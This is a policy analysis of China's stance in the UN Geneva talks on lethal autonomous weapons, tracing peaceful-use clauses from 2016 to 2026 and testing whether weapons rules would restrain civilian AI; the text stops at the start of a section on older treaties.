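# China's position that rules on autonomous weapons must not hamper peaceful AI development

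## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and China's part in them

Since 2014 governments have met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss weapons that can find and attack a target without a person giving the order. China takes part in these talks and argues, among other things, that rules on such weapons must not hinder the peaceful development of artificial intelligence (AI) or other countries' access to it. Sentences to that effect, known as peaceful-use clauses, appear both in China's own papers and in texts that every participating state accepted. These two kinds of text are very different because of how the forum works.

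### How the forum works

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its bans and restrictions are in separate protocols, each of which covers one kind of weapon or problem and binds only the states that join it. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which outlawed a weapon before anyone had used it. That protocol had 111 parties in May 2026, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. China belongs to the convention and its five protocols, as its Ministry of Foreign Affairs noted in an October 2024 statement.

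In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons, which first met in November 2017. The group is broader than the small panel of specialists its name suggests. *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2018), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' account of the April 2018 session, explains that any interested state may attend, along with UN agencies, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and registered campaign groups. Eighty-four countries attended that session.

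Both the GGE and the conferences of the parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that nobody objects. One objection is enough to keep a sentence, or a whole decision, out of the text. Delegates therefore trade wording until the most reluctant state is willing to stay silent, and the result tends to be close to what that state wanted. A government may also let a sentence it dislikes pass because it got its way on another. The UN General Assembly in New York adopts resolutions by majority vote, but they do not bind states the way a treaty does. This is why resolutions can pass by wide margins in New York while the texts agreed in Geneva contain very little.

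The kind of document a sentence comes from therefore matters a good deal. A national working paper gives one government's view and needs nobody else's approval. In a paper submitted on 27 November 2025, for instance, China (2025) defended the consensus rule and asked the GGE to seek substantive progress soon. A delegate reads an oral statement aloud in the room, and the delegation may or may not publish the text afterwards. If it doesn't, outsiders depend on recordings or attendees' notes.

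An agreed report, by contrast, contains only sentences that every party has let stand. In a United Nations transcript from September 2026, the GGE's chair presents such a report to a preparatory committee and says the group adopted it by consensus on 4 September, after three years of work. China, the United States and Russia all accepted every sentence in a report like that, so crediting a sentence to China would require another document showing who proposed it. An agreed report records what states could say together, but it is not a treaty and creates no new legal duty.

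### The weapons and the software

The official term for autonomous weapons is lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), but states have not agreed on a legal definition. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, uses the common shorthand of weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention.

The GGE's September 2026 report contains a longer working description. As 日本時事新聞 summarises it, a LAWS combines a weapon with technological components, can identify, select and attack a target without an operator stepping in, and may cause death. The description excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the timing. On that reading, it covers a drone sent to patrol a valley for six hours and attack any tank it comes across, but not a cruise missile sent at a chosen building at a chosen hour.

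Much of the technology in such a drone is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. For example, a program that finds a human figure in the picture from a drone's camera and keeps the drone pointed at it can help a mountain rescue team look for a lost hiker. If the same program is put in a drone that carries an explosive charge, with an added instruction to fly into whatever it has found, the drone becomes a weapon that picks out a person and kills them. Nearly all of the code is the same in both drones. China's worry about peaceful AI starts from this overlap, though the overlap alone does not settle whether a rule about the armed drone would affect the rescue drone.

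### What China has asked for

In a December 2016 position paper for the CCW's Fifth Review Conference, China supported a legally binding protocol on the use of LAWS, and the word "use" has proved important.

On 13 April 2018, the last day of that month's GGE session, China went further and called for a new protocol to prohibit the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Wareham describes this as the first time China had said it wanted to negotiate such a protocol. That seems slightly inconsistent with the 2016 paper, in which China had already backed a protocol about use, but the 2018 proposal seems to differ in that it would forbid use. Wareham reports that when the campaign asked how far the ban would go, the delegation said China supports banning the use of these weapons "but not development or production."

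This is a campaign group's account of its own exchange with diplomats, so some caution is warranted. But the campaign wanted as many supporters of a full ban as it could get, and it put China on its list, which then had 26 states. It had no obvious reason to invent a limit on China's support.

Under a ban of this sort, a state could design, test, build and stockpile fully autonomous weapons, and would break the rule only by using one. Limiting the ban to use has some basis in the treaty itself, whose full title refers to prohibiting or restricting the *use* of certain weapons. China was also offering more than the other large military powers. At the same session, the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council (France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) all rejected any move to negotiate new law on the subject, as did Israel.

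China has preferred to urge restraint in developing autonomous weapons rather than seek a ban on their development. Its arms control ambassador, Li Song, presented a position paper on military AI at the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. The South China Morning Post quoted Li as saying that countries, "especially great powers", should exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems, which leaves each government to judge its own conduct. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed five characteristics, all of which a weapon must have before a ban would apply to it.

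Since then China has made its support for the treaty conditional. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), an article by the researcher Gerald Mako, quotes a 2024 statement in which China backed a binding instrument only "when conditions are ripe". In October 2025 the Chinese delegation repeated the point to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and said that consensus on the "working characterisations" of LAWS and on the scope of regulation had to come first. It also called the CCW the most appropriate forum for the subject.

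The delegation published that statement in Chinese and English, and the two versions differ slightly. In the English text, the parties should "seek consensus" on these matters before negotiating. In the Chinese text, they should first *reach* agreement (达成一致). The Chinese wording is stricter because it requires an agreement to exist before negotiations begin, whereas the parties could start negotiating while still seeking consensus. The forum's own rule makes the condition stricter still, because agreement on what LAWS are and which ones to regulate needs the consent of all the parties, so any one of them, including China, can block it.

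China's votes in New York fit this position. On 6 November 2025 the First Committee adopted draft resolution L.41, which urged the completion of elements for an instrument on LAWS, with 156 states in favour. China abstained, as the Lieber Institute article records, while the United States and Russia voted against. (Those are the committee's figures. The full Assembly votes separately on the drafts that its committees send up.)

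A year later, on 29 October 2026, the committee voted on a draft that called on the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. It passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained, as it had the year before.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for their Seventh Review Conference, the first in five years. In 2023 they had asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The GGE's Dutch chair had developed those elements through successive drafts, known as the rolling text. The parties now had to decide what the GGE should do next, and in particular whether to negotiate a treaty based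 on that text. 日本時事新聞 compares the main proposals with the final decision as follows.

| Proposal or decision | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 4 November | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, 13 November | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
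| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Final decision | An instrument whose legal nature remains open | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

The United States argued that states can revise a non-binding text more easily as technology changes and can apply it without waiting for ratification. It also held that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

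*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written from Geneva, gives the most detailed account of the week. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority still supported the proposal for a protocol by 2028 early in the week, and at midweek the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). By Thursday evening all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday "protocol" became "framework protocol", a term that, according to Løvold, nobody really seemed to understand.

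The majority kept making concessions through the night. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and no longer included the promise of a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone. Shortly before five on 21 November, the conference adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

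Russia blocked the negotiating mandate at the last and decisive step. Løvold's account of this is uncertain in places, because the drafting took place behind closed doors and he marks several details as hearsay, including the claim that the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The final document names no objectors. But Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, also reports that Russia led the objections, and cites diplomats from inside the negotiations who accused Russia of deliberate filibustering.

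The role of the United States is less clear. Løvold describes it as weakening the text alongside Russia. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces part of a Swissinfo report that lists the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. But the diplomats who spoke to the Guardian contrasted the Americans with the Russians and said the Americans were looking for a text that everyone could accept. These accounts are compatible. The United States opposed a binding mandate, and said so in writing beforehand, but it also seems to have been willing to accept a compromise. Russia was unwilling to do so for most of the night.

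None of these accounts names China as an objector. The only evidence of what it did say is one second-hand sentence in Bot Mutiny's summary, which lists China and Iran alongside European and NATO states as having "expressed support or willingness for a new protocol". The phrase is vague, and the same summary lists Britain, France, Germany and Turkey, all NATO members, among the countries that resisted a binding law. "Willingness" could easily describe a delegation that repeated its line of October 2025 and favoured a protocol once conditions were mature. The sentence does not prove that China had dropped its condition, particularly since China had abstained three weeks earlier on a resolution asking for negotiations.

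The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The Swiss view has some merit, because the GGE must now write an instrument, whereas before it only had to list what one might contain. It must also recommend whether the parties should adopt that instrument as a binding protocol. But it has to agree on the recommendation by consensus, so the states that kept the word "negotiate" out of the mandate can also block a recommendation for a binding protocol.

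China's condition is arguably now half met. The September 2026 report describes what LAWS are, neither China nor any other party blocked that description, and the Review Conference endorsed it. Agreement on scope is still missing. In a paper for the conference, the ICRC noted that the GGE had been unable to agree on the content of any prohibitions or restrictions, and that a ban on autonomous weapons with unpredictable behaviour had been dropped from the final text despite wide support. In its October 2025 statement, China did not say how much agreement would be enough. The GGE takes the subject up again on 1 March 2027.

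## What the Chinese and UN texts say, 2016 to 2026

The sentences about peaceful AI in the Geneva documents are similar enough to be easily confused. Some speakers want civilian research left alone, while others want the same for AI technology in general. They also disagree about what might get in the way, from a badly drawn definition to barriers put up by other governments.

### The 2016 paper

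*The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review* (2016) has no peaceful-use clause. It mentions civilian technology once, in the paragraph on definitions, where China asks states to distinguish "between civilian and military" uses when they settle the scope of LAWS. In the same sentence, China asks them to separate offensive from defensive uses, anti-personnel from auxiliary ones, and lethal from non-lethal ones.

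China's December 2016 paper does not state its later position on peaceful AI. It doesn't say that regulation might harm civilian technology, or that anyone's access to it is at risk. One could infer a worry about civilian AI from this passage, since a rule about LAWS cannot apply to civilian uses if states leave those uses out of the definition. But most of the paper is about the dangers of the weapons. China doubts that they could tell soldiers from civilians, says they are incapable of proportionate decisions, and warns that developing and using them would make wars easier to start and more frequent.

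### The agreed sentence of November 2017

Eleven months later, a peaceful-use clause appeared in a text that every participating state accepted, the report that the GGE adopted on 17 November 2017 at the end of its first session. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report*, a summary from a Geneva-based digital policy observatory, one of the report's conclusions is that, because the technologies have a dual nature, the group's work "should not hamper progress in or access to" civilian research, development and use.

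The GGE's own work is the possible obstacle here. The word "access" adds something because a rule could restrict access to a technology without hampering progress in developing it. For example, a rule might leave a laboratory in Zurich free to develop a navigation program but stop a company in Lagos from buying it.

*In pursuit of the unizonk* (Acheson 2017), a daily report for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes part of the drafting. The GGE's chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, tabled a first draft on 16 November that referred to "peaceful uses". France wanted to delete the reference because it went without saying, and Brazil wanted to keep it. A second draft and a final text followed the next day, and both are in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. At some point during these revisions, "peaceful uses" seems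 to have become civilian research, development and use.

China objected to the first draft listing campaign groups by name. It asked the chair to delete the paragraph on international humanitarian law and another on human-machine interaction, and to replace "military application" with "humanitarian implications". It also said it saw no consensus on the draft's conclusions but would go along with them if other states were content. Acheson records no comment from China about peaceful uses.

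This is decent evidence that China did not push for the clause in the room, since Acheson noted many smaller Chinese amendments. It isn't proof, because the daily reports are summaries and a delegation can also give the chair a sentence in private before a draft comes out. The records don't name a proposer. Brazil, which had just declared its support for a ban, is the only state they show defending the phrase.

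Other supporters of a treaty shared Brazil's concern. *Confronting reality* (Acheson, 2017) reports that on the session's opening day Iraq called for steps towards a prohibition and urged that a ban not hamper peaceful uses of the technology. Cuba, which also wanted a binding instrument, asked a panel of experts whether a ban would necessarily interfere with such uses. At least some of the demand to protect civilian AI in 2017 therefore came from states that wanted strong rules on weapons, so making this demand did not show that a government opposed regulation.

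China came closest to the subject that week when it and the United States asked a panel how self-driving cars relate to autonomous weapons (Acheson 2017, *Losing control*). A day later, China spoke at length about a future in which robots fight each other and war becomes more frequent, and it urged states not to "build the fence after the sheep are eaten". Acheson's account of these remarks (2017, *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*) includes nothing about civilian AI. China submitted none of the session's ten working papers.

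The clause had modest legal weight from the start. Kazakhstan suggested that the group "conclude" the points in the draft rather than "affirm" them, but the chair was wary, for legal reasons, of suggesting that the group had concluded anything.

### China and Russia in April 2018

The following spring, China set out its own version in a position paper, which the UN numbered WP.7. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes China as arguing that there should be no "pre-set premises or prejudged outcome which may impede the development of AI technology".

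The quoted words include neither "peaceful" nor "civilian", so taken literally they cover AI for missiles as well as AI for hospitals. The surrounding passage may narrow this a little, since Kania mentions that China was stressing AI's importance to development, which suggests China had the economy in mind.

The obstacle in the sentence is also an unusual one. China was not objecting to a ban as such. It was objecting to states deciding things too early, before the discussion had run its course, which is close to its long-standing demand that they settle the definition first. (The same paper already listed the five characteristics that China put forward again in 2022.)

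Russia had made a similar point in a paper dated 4 April, which the UN numbered WP.6, just before China's. Russia (2018) wrote that nothing in a working definition should undermine current research in "peaceful robotics and artificial intelligence". This is narrower than China's sentence because it includes the word "peaceful" and guards only against an overly broad definition.

Russia had other reasons for wanting a narrow definition. In the same paper, it argued that existing highly automated weapons should not count as LAWS, and it opposed discussing drones under that heading at all. It had already raised the civilian side in November 2017, when it asked experts how far a CCW protocol could control AI development in private companies, as Acheson records.

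Other delegations made much the same point in discussion, though it is hard to tell which ones. The Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair’s summary of the discussion* (2018), which covers the April session, includes the unattributed point that regulation "should refrain from restricting the application of new technologies in the civilian sector". The chair's revised summary, in that year's final report, records that "many delegations" stressed this point, presumably meaning more than China and Russia, and extends it to the development of civilian technologies as well as their application. The chair prepared both summaries on his own responsibility, so neither has the status of agreed text.

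### The guiding principles

The GGE agreed on a text at the end of August 2018, when it adopted its report for the year. Paragraph 21 of the report (Group of Governmental Experts, 2018) lists ten "possible guiding principles". Under the ninth, 21(i), discussions and "any potential policy measures" under the convention "should not hamper progress in or access to peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies".

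The 2017 version mentioned only the GGE's work as a possible source of harm, while this version also includes any policy the parties might adopt. It also replaces "civilian research and development and use" with "peaceful uses", returning to the phrase in the chair's first draft of the year before. The terms differ slightly. A defence ministry that uses AI to schedule truck repairs is arguably using it peacefully, but the use is not civilian.

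This principle looks like a revision of the 2017 conclusion rather than something taken from China's WP.7, although WP.7 came out only four months before it. The 2017 conclusion, as Digital Watch summarised it, already included the phrase about hampering "progress in or access to" a technology, while China's quoted sentence has a different verb, object and obstacle. China and many others may still have argued for keeping the principle.

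The principle commits states to little. The GGE affirmed the whole list "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so a state that accepted it could still argue for almost anything later. Diplomats also choose carefully between "must" and "should", and this principle uses the weaker word. Policy measures "should not" hamper peaceful uses, whereas elsewhere on the list humans "must" retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons and states "must" ensure accountability.

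The list also includes 21(e), which says that states developing or acquiring these weapons should consider the risk of proliferation and of terrorist groups acquiring them. Acting on this could mean limiting access to some of the underlying technology and so conflict with 21(i), which is about keeping that access open. The report doesn't explain how to weigh the two principles against each other.

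Among the risks of autonomous weapons that delegations raised, the Group of Governmental Experts noted "the possible undermining of confidence in the civilian uses of related technologies". Discussions of the clause rarely mention this risk. On this view, the weapons themselves threaten peaceful AI, because people who have seen a drone select and kill someone may not want related software driving a school bus. A state that took this risk seriously could support a ban to protect civilian AI.

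In 2019 the CCW's parties affirmed eleven guiding principles on LAWS, including the peaceful-use clause. China, Russia and the United States had all taken part in the 2018 sessions that produced the earlier list. Since 2019, delegations arguing that weapons rules should not hamper peaceful AI, whatever their views on a treaty, have been able to cite a text that all the parties accepted.

### China's papers of 2021 and 2022

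China's next version appears in the position paper that Li Song presented in December 2021, which covers military AI in general and not only LAWS. Li called the paper China's first proposal for regulating the military applications of AI, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2021).

The *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, closes with a sentence under the heading of international cooperation. Citing the dual-use nature of AI, it calls on countries to oppose "overstretching the notion of national security", to take down "man-made barriers" in science and technology, and to ensure all countries' rights "to technological progress and peaceful uses".

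The barriers China has in mind here are ones that some countries put up against others, and analysts usually take them to be export controls. China does not mean weapons rules, since it calls for stronger regulation in the same sentence, and it would be odd to describe a ban agreed by all the CCW's parties as an ideological line or a stretched idea of national security. What China wants protected has also changed, from research, technology and its uses in 2017 and 2018 to a right that belongs to countries now.

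In the paper, China also wrote that countries "need to enhance self-restraint on AI research and development activities". If this is read as literally as the 2018 sentence, it would restrain the development that China had wanted nobody to impede. The sensible reading is that China meant military research, since the whole paper is about military AI. But the 2018 sentence should then be read just as generously, and its omission of "peaceful" may be just loose drafting.

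In July 2022 China addressed LAWS again in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* for the GGE, which the UN issued on 9 August as WP.6 of that year. In paragraph 9, China warns that "general prohibitions or restrictions" may undermine countries' legitimate defence capabilities, "and even their rights to use relevant technologies peacefully".

This is the plainest Chinese statement that weapons rules could hurt peaceful AI, though it takes up only half a sentence. It mentions defence first, then uses "even" to present the effect on peaceful use as a further and perhaps less likely consequence. The word "may" softens both claims. The warning also covers only general prohibitions, since in the next paragraph China proposes to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others.

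The emphasis in "even" could come partly from a translator. The UN issued the paper only in English, but the version that China (2022) circulated in July has "(English)" in its title, which suggests that a Chinese text also existed. Translation is less likely to explain the order of the two concerns.

The 2022 paper repeats the call for self-restraint in research and development, this time in a sentence about the life cycle of weapons systems. That supports the charitable reading of the 2021 version.

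In November 2022 China gave the CCW's parties a third paper, on the ethics of AI. According to Xinhua (2022), China wanted all countries to share the benefits of AI and asked governments to oppose "exclusive groups and malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development". China had made the same complaint about other governments' conduct in 2021, in milder language. In the 2022 paper it also asked governments to prohibit uses of AI that break laws or ethical standards and to monitor the quality of AI products, so it did not oppose all restrictions on civilian AI.

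### The 2025 papers

The position next appears in writing outside the CCW, in the views on military AI that China sent the United Nations in April 2025 under a 2024 General Assembly resolution. In *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security by the Application* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), China asks states to assess risks in advance, train personnel, take measures against risk and reduce proliferation, "while not hindering innovation and peaceful uses of technologies".

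That combines in one sentence the two aims that the GGE had listed separately in 2018. It also accepts that some control over who gets the technology is legitimate, a point that the 2021 and 2022 complaints about barriers and obstruction could obscure. China doesn't say where reducing proliferation ends and hindering peaceful use begins. A country could defend its refusal to sell an advanced chip as reducing proliferation, even if the would-be buyer saw it as hindering peaceful use.

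China's working paper of 27 November 2025 for the CCW contains no peaceful-use clause. In it, China asked for balance between "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns" and did not mention civilian technology as a third interest. China probably hasn't changed its position. The paper covers the whole convention and gives more space to landmines than to AI, and in it China cites its 2021 position paper and its ethics paper by title.

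The different versions are easier to compare side by side.

| Speaker and date | What should not suffer | What might harm it |
|---|---|---|
| China, December 2016 | No clause | |
| GGE, November 2017 | Civilian research, development and use, and access to them | The GGE's own work |
| Russia, April 2018 | Research in peaceful robotics and AI | A working definition of LAWS |
| China, April 2018 | Development of AI technology | Pre-set premises or a prejudged outcome |
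| GGE, August 2018, and CCW parties, 2019 | Peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies, and access to them | Discussions and policy measures under the CCW |
| China, December 2021 | All countries' rights to technological progress and peaceful uses | Ideological lines, overstretched national security, man-made barriers |
| China, July 2022 | Countries' defence capabilities, and "even" their rights to peaceful use | General prohibitions or restrictions |
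| China, November 2022 | Other countries' technological development | Exclusive groups and malicious obstruction |
| China, April 2025 | Innovation and peaceful uses | Measures to reduce risk and proliferation |
| China, November 2025 | No clause | |

China names prohibitions or restrictions on weapons as the possible cause of harm only in the July 2022 entry. The April 2018 sentence could cover a ban, if a ban were the prejudged outcome, and the April 2025 sentence could cover limits on transfers. The GGE's principle states more directly that measures under the CCW should not hamper peaceful AI.

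### The clause and the rolling text

The guiding principles are not a treaty, so the clause's future depends partly on whether the parties include it in any instrument on LAWS they eventually adopt. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the mandate for 2024 and 2025, which required the group to take into account the CCW's existing protocols and the parties' proposals. Any delegation could therefore have asked for a peaceful-use clause in the rolling text. Whether the 2026 version contains one is unconfirmed.

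If the clause is left out, the 2019 principle still stands, because the parties affirmed it separately. If the clause is included, its effect would depend largely on where the drafters put it. In a preamble, it would mainly guide how states read the rest of the text. As an operative article of a binding protocol, it could give a government grounds to argue that a particular control on technology breaks the agreement. The drafters would then have to define "hamper", which none of the versions since 2017 has done.

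## Whether weapons rules would restrain civilian AI

A rule about weapons does not obviously affect a company that makes none. China came closest to explaining the connection in its 2022 working paper, which makes a short argument about how weapons work and then warns against hampering peaceful use.

### China's argument

China begins with the definition of LAWS, asking states to concentrate on platforms that carry a lethal payload. It argues that because the underlying technologies are dual-use, a broader discussion will produce more disagreements and make any outcome less likely. This argument is about keeping the talks manageable and doesn't yet involve harm to civilian industry.

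China lists observation, orientation, decision and action among the links of the "killing chain", the series of steps from noticing something to attacking it. A weapon can be autonomous at some links and not others, as when a drone searches a road by itself but a pilot decides whether to fire. China argues that autonomy at certain links need not have indiscriminate effects, and it bases its warning about defence and peaceful use on this point.

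The inference is reasonable for defence, since a ban on all autonomy in weapons would cover autopilots, which hardly anyone wants to outlaw. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, similarly says that autonomy in tasks other than selecting and engaging targets is unlikely to be a serious concern.

But the inference doesn't extend to peaceful use. China's premises are all about weapons, and it gives no step by which banning a weapon would stop a farmer from using a drone to inspect crops. (The paper is also a little inconsistent. It treats autonomous reconnaissance drones as outside the killing chain, although observation is the first link on its own list.)

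China calls the weapons it would prohibit "unacceptable" and the ones it would only regulate "acceptable". The five characteristics define the unacceptable kind.

Suppose an army sends a drone with an explosive charge to patrol a road. The manufacturer trained the drone's vision software and froze it before launch. The drone looks for military vehicles and dives into any it finds without asking for approval, but an operator watches the video and can call off the attack.

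| Characteristic | China's definition | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A sufficient lethal charge and means | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | No, because the operator can step in |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to stop the operation once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, if it attacks only military vehicles |
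| Evolution | Learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, because its software is frozen |

China's ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics, so the drone would fall outside it if it lacked any one of them. If the army removed the radio so that nobody could recall the drone, it would meet the criteria for autonomy and impossibility of termination. The ban still wouldn't cover it, because it discriminates between targets and doesn't learn.

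The evolution requirement is especially easy to avoid. UNIDIR distinguishes between systems that keep learning in use and systems that learn from a fixed set of data and can then be frozen. A manufacturer could keep any weapon outside China's ban by freezing its software. Many would want to do so anyway, since a weapon that keeps learning soon differs from the one they tested.

A ban on using weapons with all five characteristics would outlaw very little that is now lawful, because one of the five is indiscriminate killing, and international humanitarian law already forbids the use of weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. China says the list is "not limited to" these five, but if a weapon must meet every condition, adding a sixth would narrow the ban.

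China's definition of acceptable weapons is much more demanding. Such weapons must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with humanitarian law. The drone with a working recall button could qualify. The drone without a radio fits neither category, because it lacks some of the five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon but nobody can suspend it. China does not explain what should happen to such a weapon.

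One could read the definition of acceptable weapons as a requirement for every weapon outside the ban, which would make China's position considerably stricter than the five characteristics suggest. But China also wants each country to set its own measures for acceptable weapons, so international rules probably wouldn't forbid an army from reading the definition more loosely.

### The drone under a two-tier approach

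SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the two-tier approach as prohibiting certain autonomous weapons and placing specific limits and requirements on all the others. China's scheme also has these two tiers. The disagreement is over which weapons the prohibition should cover and how much of the regulation states should write together.

Supporters of the approach draw the line in different places. *Laws for LAWS* (Minor, 2023) describes a version that would prohibit systems that do not allow sufficient human control. France (2024) wants states to renounce systems they cannot use in accordance with humanitarian law. The idea also persisted at the November 2026 Review Conference, whose president said the coming work would clarify which weapons should be banned and which could be regulated, according to Sputnik's *各國同意兩年內制定監管致命自主武器協議* (2026).

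The drone with the recall button meets the description of LAWS in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as it stood on 18 December 2025, whether or not its operator can call it off. The description in the GGE's September 2026 report is similar. Switzerland argued for this result in April 2018, when it said that states should not exclude weapons that have an off switch (Pytlak, 2018, *Still in pursuit of the unizonk*).

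Whether the army may use the drone then depends on the circumstances. The draft prohibits using LAWS if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as humanitarian law requires. It would probably allow the drone on a desert road closed to civilians, but probably not on a motorway where the drone's software might mistake a removal van for an army lorry.

If the use is lawful, the draft also calls on states to ensure human judgement and control. They should limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also prevent the software from significantly changing its mission through real-time learning, and make sure that LAWS can be deactivated in time or can disable themselves. The recall button helps to meet this last requirement, whereas under China's test it is enough to exempt the drone from the ban.

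A stricter version could require a person to approve each target. The drone would fail, since its operator can only veto attacks the software has chosen. A veto might meet the rolling text's standard of "context-appropriate human judgement and control", though people could disagree about whether an operator with two seconds to react is exercising judgement.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions to a later draft. One would restrict LAWS to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, because a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry civilians in the afternoon. The other would prohibit the development and use of LAWS that are triggered by the presence of people or whose target profile represents people. The vehicle drone could meet both conditions if its user limited it to tanks and similar targets.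 A drone that looks for a human figure and flies into it would be illegal everywhere.

Suppose the firm that makes the drone's vision software also sells it to a city to count lorries. The city's system would not be banned under China's test, because it has no lethal payload. The rolling text doesn't cover it either, since LAWS must include a weapon.

Both tests therefore protect the firm's civilian business because both apply only to weapons, a requirement China expresses as lethality. China's other four characteristics reduce the number of weapons that a ban would cover but give the firm no further protection. This seriously weakens peaceful AI as an argument for the five-part test.

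The rules could, however, affect the firm's sales to the drone maker. Under the rolling text, states should test LAWS in realistic simulations, try to reduce bias in the data, and review modifications that significantly affect targeting. The firm would probably have to document its training data and help to retest some updates. That could be expensive, but only because the firm supplies a weapons programme, and the city could go on counting lorries as before.

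### From a ban on use to inspections

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of researchers that co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, made a similar argument at the GGE on 15 November 2017. Its chair, Noel Sharkey, said the group wanted to prohibit autonomy only in selecting targets and applying violent force. ICRAC (2017) said that restricting these functions in weapons would have "absolutely no impact on civilian or even other military applications".

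I think that's right about what such a ban would forbid, but "absolutely" is too strong for everything a treaty might contain.

 

A ban on the *use* of autonomous weapons would bind armed forces. A computer vision firm could not break it, because the firm doesn't carry out attacks. China proposed this kind of ban in 2018.

A ban on *production* would also bind arms manufacturers, and the firm might lose a customer. The December 2025 rolling text was a partial step towards such a ban, since under it states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot be used lawfully. On 3 September 2026 the GGE's chair removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, covered manufacturing. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting, records the chair's explanation that some delegations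 rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. The chair did not mention civilian industry. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion.

A ban on *development* is the first that might affect a laboratory. Connecting vision software to a warhead is clearly weapons development, but a university project on tracking vehicles from the air, partly funded by a defence ministry, is harder to classify. The project could continue if the drafters banned only developing the weapon, but a ban on developing the ability to track vehicles would also stop work on traffic and rescue systems. ICRAC's proposal covers development of the two functions only in weapons, which avoids most of this problem, though a cautious university might still turn down the defence ministry's money.

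*Transfer controls* could affect civilian AI directly, depending on what they cover. Controls on finished drones would not affect the vision firm, but controls on cameras, chips or trained models would require it to seek permission for sales to customers with no connection to weapons. This would affect importing countries most. Armenia regretted that the September 2026 draft did not address transfers, but it was referring to military technologies with autonomous capabilities, which would not include the city's traffic software.

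*Inspection* could restrain civilian AI the most. Two drones may look identical even if only one waits for a person's approval, so inspectors would have to examine the software, which an army could change after they left. To be effective, inspectors might also need access to suppliers' code and training data. At the end of the September session, Turkey said that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research and industry or require states to share source code or training data, according to a second United Nations transcript. The December 2025 rolling text does not provide for international inspections. It relies on states to review their own weapons and investigate their own incidents.

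Intrusive inspections and controls on components therefore pose the greatest risks to civilian AI, while a badly drafted ban on development poses a smaller one. China's 2022 argument was about how many weapons to prohibit, which is largely a separate matter.

UNIDIR's account of the dual-use problem gives some support to both sides. UNIDIR notes that governments have regulated dual-use technologies before, through treaties on chemical and biological weapons and through groups of states that control exports. But it also reports that some governments feared being denied technologies and locked out of important industries. It considers traditional controls less likely to succeed here because the technology has so many users and so much private investment.

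*Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris 2016) lists two goals of regulation: preventing hostile development and use, and controlling access to materials, equipment and knowledge. A ban on LAWS pursues the first goal, while the fear of being denied access concerns the second. States can adopt a ban without access controls, although they would be less sure that others were obeying it.

### Older treaties that protect peaceful use

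Three older treaties combine restrictions on weapons with protection for peaceful technology, and China belongs to all of them.

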